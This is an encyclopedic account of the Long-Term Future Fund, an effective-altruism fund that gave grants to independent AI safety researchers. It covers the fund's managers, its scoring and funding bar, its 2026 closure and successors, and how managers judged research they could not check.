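# The Long-Term Future Fund as a funder of independent AI safety researchers

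## What the fund was, whom it paid and why it closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants to people and projects trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. It opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. Many of its grants went to independent AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They work on personal grants, with no employer or university directing their research. The part of the grant that covers their living costs, in place of a salary, is called a stipend.

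The LTFF was one of four funds in EA Funds, which ran on donations. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The other three funds covered animal welfare, global health and development, and the movement's infrastructure. According to a 2023 organizational update from EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) developed the funds in 2017, largely while it was at the startup program Y Combinator. EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020, but the two later announced that they would merge, with a target date of 1 July 2025.

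The LTFF was formally a longtermist fund, meaning that it gave great moral weight to how the far future turns out. Its remit included pandemics and better forecasting, but in its last years it focused mostly on AI risk.

### The managers and the growth of the fund

Fund managers, who evaluated applications, generally worked on the LTFF for a few hours a week alongside another job. Four of them appear often in its public record. Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, became chair in February 2021, and two months later also took a job at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety in this period (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong. Linchuan Zhang, who goes by Linch, was a senior researcher at the research organization Rethink Priorities and started volunteering for the fund in early 2022. Caleb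 Parikh led EA Funds as a whole and was for a time its only full-time employee. All four answered questions from the public in Linch Zhang, Caleb Parikh and colleagues (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a thread on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

When Bergal arrived, the fund ran three application rounds a year, each with roughly 50 applications and about $450,000 to give away. As chair, she replaced the rounds with rolling applications. A funder with fixed rounds or a narrow program can miss someone whose fellowship ends next month and who has to choose between a research idea and a job. Bergal guessed that the change gave the LTFF access to good grants that other funders could not reach. EA Funds' announcement of the change invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000 or more, for purposes including career exploration, student scholarships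 and top-ups for poorly paid academics.

The fund's grantmaking rose steeply. The first two rows below come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), and the lifetime totals come from EA Funds' post launching the LTFF's successor. The averages are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
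| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | about $35,000 |
| 2017 to 2026 | – | more than 820 | just under $35 million | about $42,000 |

Applications roughly quadrupled between the first two periods and grants rose almost eightfold, while the average grant shrank a little, so the fund grew by paying more people. It made nearly a third of all its grants in the year to March 2023, so most general statements about the LTFF rely on data from that year.

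Bergal thought several of the fund's varied grantees had turned out especially well, including the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy, and SERI MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. In 2023 many MATS participants applied to the fund for money to continue the research they had begun in the program. John Wentworth is a clear example of an independent researcher. He works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The EA Funds' *December 2021* payout report, a public list of grants with written reasons for some of them, includes $50,000 for his research, but the managers recommended that grant to a private donor instead of paying it from the fund.

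In a comment under Bergal's post, Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, gave a less flattering reason why the fund favored individuals. The managers had little time, she wrote, and new organizations with large budgets take a long time to evaluate. The managers also relied on their own networks, which made it easy to fund effective altruists and members of the rationalist community around LessWrong, and much harder to spot promising people they didn't know.

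### In what sense it was the main funder

Calling the LTFF the main funder of independent AI safety researchers means, strictly, that it paid more of them than anyone else did. Its total spending on AI safety was small compared with that of other funders. In the September 2023 thread, Zhang guessed that Open Philanthropy made about as many longtermist grants as the LTFF, at 10 to 20 times the size. The LTFF gave out about $10 million in 2022, so by that guess Open Philanthropy gave roughly $100 million to $200 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, was also larger than the LTFF. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million for a single round, about what the LTFF granted in nine years. Even Lightspeed Grants, a much younger program, recommended $9.62 million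 in 2023, by the SFF's count.

The comparison is less clear by number of grants. Habryka estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year and that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team alone made 350 to 450. His first estimate for that team was 50 to 100, because he forgot about half of it. Zhang counted 10 to 20 longtermist grants a month in Open Philanthropy's public database and assumed that unpublished grants made up 10 to 40 percent of the true total, which implies roughly 130 to 400 a year. Both were estimating another organization's work from outside, and neither estimate gives the LTFF a clear lead in grants of all kinds.

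However, Bergal, who by then worked for both funders, wrote in the same thread that Open Philanthropy had one person making technical AI safety grants full-time and no open application for "object-level" safety work, meaning the research itself rather than, say, recruiting people into the field. It did support some individuals it found by other routes. She estimated that only around 10 percent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to one of Open Philanthropy's programs.

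That figure is one person's impression, though a well-placed one. It suggests that the two funders drew on largely separate pools of applicants, but not how many of the other 90 percent Open Philanthropy would have funded if they had applied. Habryka expected that most would have waited many months for an answer, or quickly been told that Open Philanthropy had no time and that they should try the LTFF. The shared chair did little to connect the two funders. Parikh's impression was that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating good applications that the LTFF could not afford.

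For part of this time, independent researchers could also seek funding elsewhere. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, let many outsiders recommend or make grants until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Joel Becker, commenting under Bergal's post, passed on a rumor that there were between 100 and 200 of them. Manifund, a funding platform that similarly gives budgets to individual "regrantors", had 16 regrantors in August 2023.

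The claim that the LTFF funded more independent researchers than anyone else rests on the fund's own statements and its managers' estimates, because no one appears to have published an independent count. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants drawn from public sources, has some of the data needed for one. But a tally of public grants would miss some researchers, because 11 percent of the money the LTFF recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that it did not report publicly. The available evidence supports a narrower claim fairly well, that someone with a research plan and no institution had few other places to apply. In 2023 Bergal described the LTFF as the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker. It is plausible that the LTFF funded the most independent researchers as a result, but nobody has shown that it did.

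Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022, according to EA Funds' April 2023 payout report. It also covered the whole operations budget of EA Funds over the year before the split. On average, a researcher with an LTFF grant in 2022 therefore received close to half of their stipend from a funder that had not chosen them, though EA Funds pointed out in the organizational update that most of the LTFF's money had come from other donors. Bergal's supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met regularly with Parikh. Some fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in their decisions than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary.

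In 2023 the two organizations began to separate. Bergal planned to step down as chair that October. The fund was already short of money when Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a two-to-one match of other donors' gifts, up to $3.5 million over six months.

### Why it closed

Parikh explained the decision in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) index dates the post to 11 August 2026, the same morning the fund's successor launched. Zhang had already remarked in 2023 that people had been talking about shutting the LTFF in favor of some other organization since early 2022, and Bergal had written that she would be glad to see other funders take over its niche.

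According to Parikh, few funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several ran high-volume programs for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building. One of the large ones is the Alignment Project, for which the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and its partners assembled £27 million. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 grantees. Because the applications came from institutions, the program is not an obvious substitute for a funder of people who don't belong to one. Larger sums may come from private donors. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving. Chen also worries that all of this money would shrink at the same time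 if AI companies lost most of their value.

Parikh's second reason was that he doubted the field's bottleneck was hours of evaluation, as many people conclude because they expect a flood of philanthropic money from AI company employees. He argued that the ability to notice important ideas that others underrate, and to act on them, is scarcer. Full-time grantmaking is poor training for this, in his view, because it leaves little time for building organizations or doing technical work. The LTFF had instead relied on managers who mostly did the kind of work they were funding. These managers always had other work to do, and by 2026 they found it more valuable than their work for the fund. Habryka, for instance, had just started a new funding platform.

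The successor takes the opposite approach, with a full-time team. Kagan had argued for something similar in 2023, proposing to hire people with more time and less expertise and support them better. But when Bergal worked with evaluators she considered weaker, she could not tell how far to trust their summaries and ended up reading the applications herself. Nobody has yet compared the two arrangements on the same pool of applicants.

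The third reason affects independent researchers most directly. Parikh wrote that most of the LTFF's grants fit comfortably within what CEA could do as a charity, but a good share of those he was most excited about did not. These included grants to individuals and for-profit companies, and work close to policy and advocacy. He said they took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal or reputational risk, and he noticed that he had begun to adjust what he would consider to fit what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but he did not want to make it himself. Such grants remain within the new fund's scope, and CEA is working on procedures to make them easier.

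Parikh said the managers did not hand over the name because the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team using the name would start with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned.

### Where the money and the applicants went

The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to spend three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, on existing LTFF applicants and other longtermist projects, and to give the other $0.9 million, approximately, to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant.

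Like the Long-Term Future Fund, the Transformative AI Fund lets individuals apply at any time. It is led by Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds' page *Transformative AI Fund* gives the typical range as $10,000 to $150,000. The emphasis has shifted toward new projects and organizations, because EA Funds argued in the launch post that the field already has plenty of ways to find and train people but lacks organizations able to absorb the coming money. The fund is therefore designed more for people starting projects, alone or with others, than for people seeking a stipend for another year of solitary research, who are still eligible.

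Much of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform. The managers had imported almost all the LTFF applications whose applicants permitted it. Evaluators on the platform rank projects in the order in which they would fund them, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and how closely. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away in that round. If one funder with $10 million and another with $2 million both want to fund a $60,000 project, the first pays $50,000 and the second $10,000. Parikh expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months.

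Individuals can apply here too. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that staff will decide whether an applicant's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers the money on the applicant's behalf. This addresses some of the legal trouble that Parikh described at CEA. Funders on the platform can still support work that staff judge non-charitable, but only if they are free to make non-charitable grants.

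Habryka managed the fund that was sending the money, ran the platform that was receiving it, and planned to take part in the round that would allocate it. To avoid any perception of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution, which were 3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for evaluators. The waiver was worth at most about $140,000, if the whole $2.8 million went through the platform. A reader replied under the announcement that the waiver was a good move but did not address the main problem, bias in who gets the grants. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognizes it. Kagan had made much the same complaint about the LTFF itself three years earlier, and the fee waiver does not address it. The managers' defense is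 that donors had entrusted the money to their judgment in particular, and this route let them keep using that judgment.

By December 2026, Lightcone Commons had chosen its first round of grants and published a report on them. The Transformative AI Fund promised its first quarterly report, with figures on its response times, before the end of the year, and asked donors to judge it by its quarterly reports rather than its launch post. The changes also affect ordinary donors. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to give, had relied since 2023 on only two grantmakers in this area, the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both are closing (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*). Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the LTFF's successor.

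## How applications were scored and where the bar lay

The LTFF assigned each application to one fund manager, its "principal investigator", who scored it from −5 to +5 after weighing its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost. Other managers could then score it too. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, the funding bar. Zhang and Parikh described this procedure to donors in August 2023, in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* The fund had already described the scale in an earlier question thread (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

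In principle, a zero meant the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would do net harm even if it cost nothing. In practice, managers differed in how they scored projects that looked harmful. One wrote under the August post that they usually gave a project that looked slightly harmful a positive score well below the bar, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such projects negative scores but offered to change or delete a score if others felt strongly.

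Averaging the scores let an enthusiastic minority of managers get a grant approved that most of the managers would not have made. One of the people answering for the fund in 2020 thought this was close to optimal. A single opponent could also pull the average down. Scores of +5, +4 and −1 average 2.67, which was enough for a grant in early 2023 but not in August of that year.

Many applications had few scores to average. In the September 2023 thread by Linch and colleagues, Zhang wrote that two or three people evaluated each grant, and Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager, added that the number was higher near the bar and for grants where a mistake would be more serious. But Habryka wrote in the same thread that, for the vast majority of grants, one manager evaluated the application and the chair sanity-checked the evaluation. Bergal, as chair, also called this the default.

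When managers disagreed, they voted, as they did on a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The investigator strongly supported the grant, while two others who had examined it closely doubted that it met the bar. The vote went in its favor. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 that the general policy is to lean towards funding when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral.

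The managers scored applications to decide whether each one cleared the bar, and did not try to estimate how much good it would do per dollar. They took less care over the exact score when an application was clearly above or below the bar. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which grants the fund thought were its best.

Managers rarely made explicit calculations. In a comment under the April 2023 payout report, Parikh guessed that they did a back-of-the-envelope estimate for 5 to 20 percent of grants. He explained that the same manager often handled similar grants and did not need to repeat the estimate each time. Zhang more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one that was only just worth making. For example, if the breakeven grant cost $40,000 and the new application asked for $60,000, Zhang would ask whether he would rather have three projects like the breakeven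 one or two like the new one, since either option would cost $120,000.

### Why the bar rose

Until November 2022, an application needed an average above 2.0. The bar then went up to 2.5, and in July 2023 to 2.9.

In 2020 the fund generally made every grant above its bar, without explicitly considering how much money it had. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in the December 2021 payout report that the fund applied to larger institutions for money in the second half of 2021 so that it could continue this approach. Zhang recalled that in 2021 and 2022 the managers tried to some degree to share a bar with other longtermist funders, which in practice meant matching Open Philanthropy's.

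The first rise followed the collapse of FTX, which left less money for the whole field. Bergal wrote that the collapse also brought the LTFF more applications and made each decision harder. She estimated the new bar of 2.5 from the funding gaps across the field. Linch and calebp (2023) wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund would ideally have spent about $1 million a month at that bar.

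The bar rose a second time because the LTFF itself was short of cash. It had spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023 and had less than $1 million in reserve on 3 July. EA Funds expected donors to give the LTFF about $120,000 a month, which Open Philanthropy's two-to-one match would raise to $360,000. That left $640,000 a month of projects that the managers wanted to fund but could not.

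Applications rose from a monthly average of 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Habryka said that the many applications from MATS participants were urgent and better than usual. He counted the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but was unsure how valuable money beyond roughly $2 million would be.

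Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28 percent of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022 would have failed the 2.5 bar, assuming the ratings had stayed consistent. That is a substantial assumption, because a manager who scores an application by asking whether it will clear the bar may well score it differently once the bar has moved.

The fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that cleared 2.5. Zhang explained in September that the managers were holding applications that fell between the old bar and the new one while they waited for money or tried to interest other funders. An application that met the June standard could therefore still be without a grant in August.

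Zhang thought that the shortage had pushed the LTFF's bar above Open Philanthropy's. He expected grants near the LTFF's bar to be noticeably better than those near Open Philanthropy's for a few months, and the two bars to be similar again by about October. He was comparing his own fund with a competitor, and he called these views "lower-rigor takes". Open Philanthropy was also becoming stricter. Michael St Jules, commenting on the fundraising post, pointed out that about half of Open Philanthropy's earlier longtermist grants did not meet its new bar, and he found it plausible that the LTFF itself did not meet it either.

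The appeal for donations partly worked. By 13 September 2023 the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December.

### What a higher bar meant for researchers

The August post was meant to show donors what additional donations would fund. Parikh ranked the applications of the previous six months by average score and added up their costs from the top down to find the bar at each level of fundraising. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each tier, and Zhang blended them into fictional ones. One fictional researcher from each tier is described below.

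| Raised over six months | Funding bar | A grant the fund could now add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | well above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |
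| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to work for nine months with a senior researcher on safety evaluations |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD, whose earlier grant to learn the field had produced no substantial results, to move into more theoretical work |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution for six months |

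The machine learning PhD would have received a grant even if the fund had raised nothing beyond its reserves and firm promises, which came to about $1 million. The master's graduate was above the bar in the first half of 2023 but in doubt from July, because 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million tiers. The researcher with the disappointing earlier grant had a chance only under the 2022 bar. The fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months at that bar, because it had not received enough good applications.

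These sketches leave out much of what the managers looked at, especially how well each applicant suited the project. They may also make the typical grant look too small. A reader pointed out that sampling every application with equal probability gives small grants too much weight for donors who care about impact per dollar. The fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th.

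Zhang also described an applicant whom the managers would neither obviously accept nor obviously reject. This person is about to graduate or has just graduated from an Ivy League or comparable university. They want a stipend for six to twelve months, either to work on a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers, or to take an introductory course and work out which catastrophic risks matter most. They have gone to reading groups or conferences and seem more able than average, but nothing about them is exceptional. A longer track record, signs of unusual talent or more evidence of dedication would help. Evidence of deceit or reckless solo action would count against them, as would rumors of bad conduct too minor for a formal investigation.

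Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The same graduate with the same proposal would therefore probably have received a grant in October 2022 but not in December.

Eth used this portrait to answer a reader who had asked how much money in 2028 would be worth as much to the field as one more full-time AI safety researcher starting in 2023. He assumed that the marginal researcher, someone with rather stronger signals than Zhang's graduate, costs about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, paying that sum every year forever is equivalent to paying $100,000 / 0.10 = $1 million at once. After five years of growth at 10 percent, this becomes $1 million × 1.1⁵, or about $1.6 million in 2028. He concluded that a person about as good as the marginal researcher was worth $1 million to $2 million in 2028 donations. He thought that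 a decent number of people were probably worth ten times as much, and very few a hundred times as much. Lauro Langosco, another guest manager, offered a rougher guess of $500,000 to $10 million.

Eth assumed that in 2028 the field would still have one dominant donor who cared about AI safety as much as in 2023, and that AI would not have changed what money can buy. He also ignored rising wages and treated the researcher's career as endless. Ignoring the end of a career matters little if the career is long, since thirty years of payments are worth about $940,000 at his 10 percent discount rate. If AI systems replaced the researcher after ten years, the figure would fall to about $610,000, or $1 million in 2028. Eth based the 10 percent rate on the long-run return on US shares after inflation, which has been closer to 7 percent. At 7 percent, Eth's 2028 figure rises to $2 million.

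A more basic limitation is that the calculation starts from the researcher's cost. It gives their value only if the field funds people until the last one is just worth the money, which is what a funding bar is supposed to ensure. Eth noted that someone exactly at the bar adds almost nothing once the cost of their grant is subtracted, but he thought few people would be that close.

### The bar after the shortage

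Zhang and colleagues say the bar peaked around September 2023. They give no figure for the peak, but they mention several increases that year, so it may have been higher than 2.9. In November the fund published a second set of fictional applications, all narrowly rejected. Two of the applicants had considerably stronger records than the graduate in Zhang's borderline example. One, who had written several well-received posts, asked for $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research. The other, who had two workshop papers and a fairly successful earlier LTFF grant, asked for $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models.

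Donations then lowered the bar again. In their June 2024 payout report, Zhang and colleagues put it at about its early 2023 level, which would be 2.5. They told donors to read the November rejections as applications that the fund would now narrowly accept.

Acceptance rates show how much harder it had become to get a grant. They are best compared without desk rejections, which the fund makes after a quick look at an application.

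| Period | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Accepted, all applications |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% (159 of 672) | 19.3% (159 of 825) |

These figures imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications in the first period and less than a fifth in the second, so the extra rejections in the second period came after a full evaluation. The money shortage could account for most of them. Starting from a 50 percent acceptance rate, cutting 28 percent of grants lowers the rate to 36 percent, and holding back 40 percent of the remaining grants lowers it to about 22 percent, close to the actual rate. The match is partly luck, because the first period already includes some months at the 2.5 bar, and Bergal expected the fund to make several of the held grants later.

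The Long-Term Future Fund's third post on marginal grants, published in November 2024, mixes projects it narrowly funded with projects it narrowly rejected. One applicant, who had published in major machine learning venues, wanted $60,000 for six months of independent research on whether language models can tell what point in time they are in, and how this might help them deceive. Another, who had a full-time job in industry, wanted $6,000 to work at weekends on replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs. The fund gave no numerical bar this time, and one reader complained that they could not tell which projects had passed. If the bar was still near 2.5, either the applicants around it had become stronger since Zhang described them or the managers had started scoring more harshly. The examples are fictional composites, so they are not enough to show which of these happened.

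### What the managers told applicants

In the September 2023 thread, a reader asked what the fund looked for in junior people seeking independent research grants in AI governance. Zhang named experience of fairly independent research and access to good mentors. He said both made the person less likely to lose direction or become depressed. His reasons would apply equally to technical research. Langosco said it depended on whether the person or the proposal seemed promising, and that he did not see many easy opportunities in governance research.

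Zhang thought applicants entering a crowded area had to show that they knew the earlier work and explain why theirs was different or better. They could also justify their work by saying openly that the area just needed more hours.

Researchers who applied for a second grant tended to face a higher bar. One manager explained in 2020 that the fund was willing to support projects that would probably fail, but would not renew them once they had clearly failed. The same manager wanted a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant, while some colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside organizations and were more willing to fund independent work.

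Zhang first advised rejected applicants not to take his opinion too seriously. "I'm just one guy", he wrote, and he worried that younger applicants in particular overrated his judgement relative to their own. He expected the fund's decisions to be at least as noisy as those of universities and employers, because it would rarely find out whether it had been right. He suggested that applicants who still believed in their project pursue it in their own time or look for money elsewhere, and that those who found no suitable work take a well-paid job and donate. Applicants could also reapply to the LTFF once their application was substantially stronger. He asked them not to work on making AI more capable at one of the leading companies.

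## How grantmakers judged research they could not check

Much of the research the LTFF funded was illegible, meaning that outsiders could not judge its quality from papers, results or credentials. A mathematical theory of how future AI systems might reason, for example, can take years to produce anything testable, and only a few people may understand it well enough to tell whether it is making progress. A manager could take an inside view of such work, judging from their own understanding whether it would succeed. They could also take an outside view, judging from indirect signs such as the applicant's past output and references.

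In the April 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka describes funding Alexander Turner, whose research direction he thought was wrong, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose main work he had barely studied.

### Turner and the argument from surprise

Turner's early research was on impact measures, which quantify an AI system's side effects so that it can be trained to avoid them. When Habryka first recommended him for $30,000 in 2019, he thought this work was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. But he admired how Turner had read and reviewed a series of mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and soon made original contributions. Even so, Habryka wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant unless other researchers he trusted had been excited about impact measures. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* payout report reprints this reasoning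 beside a note from 2020, in which Habryka was still skeptical but "substantially more open" to insights from the approach.

By 2023 Turner had moved on to shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values, and to steering language models by altering their internal activations. Habryka still disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's work, but he called the grants to Turner probably among the best the fund had made in recent years and recommended a full-time stipend for another year.

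Habryka had expected Turner's approach to be fruitless. Turner then produced more interesting insight than he expected, so Habryka reasoned that he had been at least partly wrong. He also thought that rewarding work that shows a funder to be wrong is more important than rewarding work whose effects the funder can already predict. In 2020 he had added that other people are less likely to pursue an approach that many doubt.

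Beating a low expectation is weak evidence by itself, because someone who expects no insight will be surprised by even a little. In a fund with hundreds of grantees, some will also exceed expectations by luck. The evidence for Turner is stronger because Habryka had followed his work through several projects over four years, and thought it was both high quality and better than expected.

It is harder to say whether the surprise should change a manager's mind about the direction or only about the researcher. Suppose a manager gives a direction a 10 percent chance of being fruitful, and thinks a fruitful direction is three times as likely as an unfruitful one to produce a good insight. A good insight then raises the chance to 25 percent. But if a gifted researcher would produce one either way, the chance stays at 10 percent, and the manager has learned only that the researcher is gifted. That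 would justify funding Turner again, but not funding other people to work on shard theory. Habryka's remarks fit this second case better, since he was still not very excited about shard theory in 2023.

The argument also works only if the manager can recognize an insight. Habryka understood Turner's work well enough to disagree with it, but he did not explain how it had changed his mind, writing that he had neither the space nor the time. Making research look more legible can also make it harder to judge. Habryka regretted the formal, academic presentation of Turner's theorems on power-seeking, which had led people to read too much into them, and he believed Turner regretted it too.

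### Kosoy and the argument from references

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) payout report includes $100,000 for her, and Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in the round. He did not fully understand the agenda, so he relied mainly on references from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is one of the oldest AI safety organizations, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and from a few independent researchers. Almost all the people he consulted thought the agenda was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising one.

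In 2023 Habryka recommended another $100,000 to cover half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. He had still engaged relatively little with her agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He again had good references for her, and comments he had seen her make elsewhere suggested a deep understanding of alignment. He warned that he was deferring to others so much that he did not particularly trust his own predictions about the work.

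This reasoning assumes that the referees understood the agenda and that the ability Kosoy showed in other discussions carries over to it. Habryka did not find anyone who could explain the agenda to him, which is a reason to doubt that the referees understood it. The second assumption is plausible but uncertain, because a good critic of other people's theories may not be able to build one. Habryka could at least check the evidence of her ability himself, since he had read her reviews of other researchers' articles and had benefited from her earlier, more accessible work.

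Deference becomes circular when the opinions a funder collects depend on one another or on the funder's own decision. For example, a MIRI researcher might recommend someone to the LTFF, a second funder might take the LTFF's grant as a sign of quality, and the LTFF might then take the second funder's money as confirmation. All three would appear to agree, but only the MIRI researcher would have judged the work. MIRI paid half the stipend, which shows that it was willing to back its opinion with money. But MIRI researchers had already been among the referees in 2020, so the payment adds little independent evidence. Habryka did not name the referees he used in 2023, so readers cannot tell how much they overlapped with the 2020 referees.

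The $35,000 grant to John Wentworth in 2021 was judged less independently. Evan Hubinger, the manager who wrote it up, worked at MIRI. He cited his own enthusiasm and that of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and argued that MIRI researchers were a good group to consult about this kind of theory. That may well be true, since few people elsewhere worked on it, but it means that one small group both produced the research and vouched for it. The grant did not depend on the group's opinion, because Hubinger had read Wentworth's work and judged the new project very exciting himself.

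Hubinger also wanted researchers who had done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so they could pursue ideas the managers found unconvincing. The managers sometimes extended this trust to a researcher's collaborators. Hubinger supported a small grant to David Reber largely because Reber would work with Michael Cohen, whose record he respected. He explained that he preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). Reber later left the project, and the fund paid James Bernardi $28,320 to take it up. EA Funds reported in December 2021 that Habryka had likewise funded an apprentice of Wentworth's for $45,000 despite having "little information" about the apprentice. A researcher's record is good evidence about their own next project but weaker evidence about someone they have chosen to train.

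### How other managers went about it

Adam Gleave, who managed grants while doing a PhD in AI safety, doubted that many people could be productive in isolation, but in 2021 he supported a $60,000 grant for Adam Shimi to spend a year moving from theoretical computer science into alignment. Gleave had read Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and thought it an excellent introduction. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everyone accepted, but he expected the attempt to expose hidden assumptions. Shimi had research experience from a PhD, spent about an hour a week with Hubinger as an informal mentor, and wanted a job at an organization once pandemic conditions made one easier to find.

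Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations between them, although they had appeared at reasonable conferences, including a leading one. He did not know their field well enough to judge them, so he gave more weight to Shimi's recent AI work, which he could judge. Hubinger did not vote because he was working with Shimi, but he is listed as the evaluator of a $17,355 top-up later that year.

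When Gleave renewed Joe Collman's funding in July 2021, he credited Collman with finding a new problem in AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He could not fully assess Collman's latest idea because it had no detailed write-up yet. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt, since high-risk research may not show early results, but said he would put more weight on concrete output next time.

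Bergal relied on her own reading when there was work to read. She supported up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo's PhD on the analogy between human intelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because she thought he had written the best explanation she knew of why AGI might threaten humanity's existence. She quoted his case for the topic and added only that she agreed with it. Lee Sharkey proposed monitoring the internal processes of AI agents as they run. Bergal read some preliminary work and asked several safety researchers about the proposal. When she had less evidence, she relied on reputation. She treated Rethink Priorities' application for its new longtermist team like a request from several independent researchers. One of them was Zhang, who later became a fund manager. She had read none of his written research, but she knew his forecasting record and had heard from several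 researchers that he was smart.

Zhang was unusually open about the limits of his judgment. When he evaluated a $17,000 grant to an anonymous researcher studying how new biotechnology could be misused, he asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both were positive. In a report with colleagues, Zhang wrote that this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but that he had to defer to advisors more than he liked.

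Zhang could not always judge the value of research even after the results were published. He described work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, as one of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, and credited both the fund's grantees and Anthropic. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because only it gave enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but said he lacked the technical expertise to decide.

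Habryka gave more weight than these colleagues to how applicants reasoned in public. He supported David Manheim though he had no enthusiasm for the specific project, and said he probably would not have done so without Manheim's record of open discussion online. Public reasoning gives a manager something to check when the research itself is hard to assess, but relying on it favors people who enjoy writing on forums such as LessWrong, which Habryka ran.

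### Where the managers disagreed

In the September 2023 thread by Linch and colleagues, Zhang said that a project one manager found exciting could look useless to another. Sometimes one manager had an inside view that a project could help save the world, and the others did not share it. In other cases no manager had such a view, but the applicant had done useful work before or was endorsed by people who had, and managers disagreed about how much this should count. Turner's and Kosoy's grants both depended on managers giving such evidence a lot of weight.

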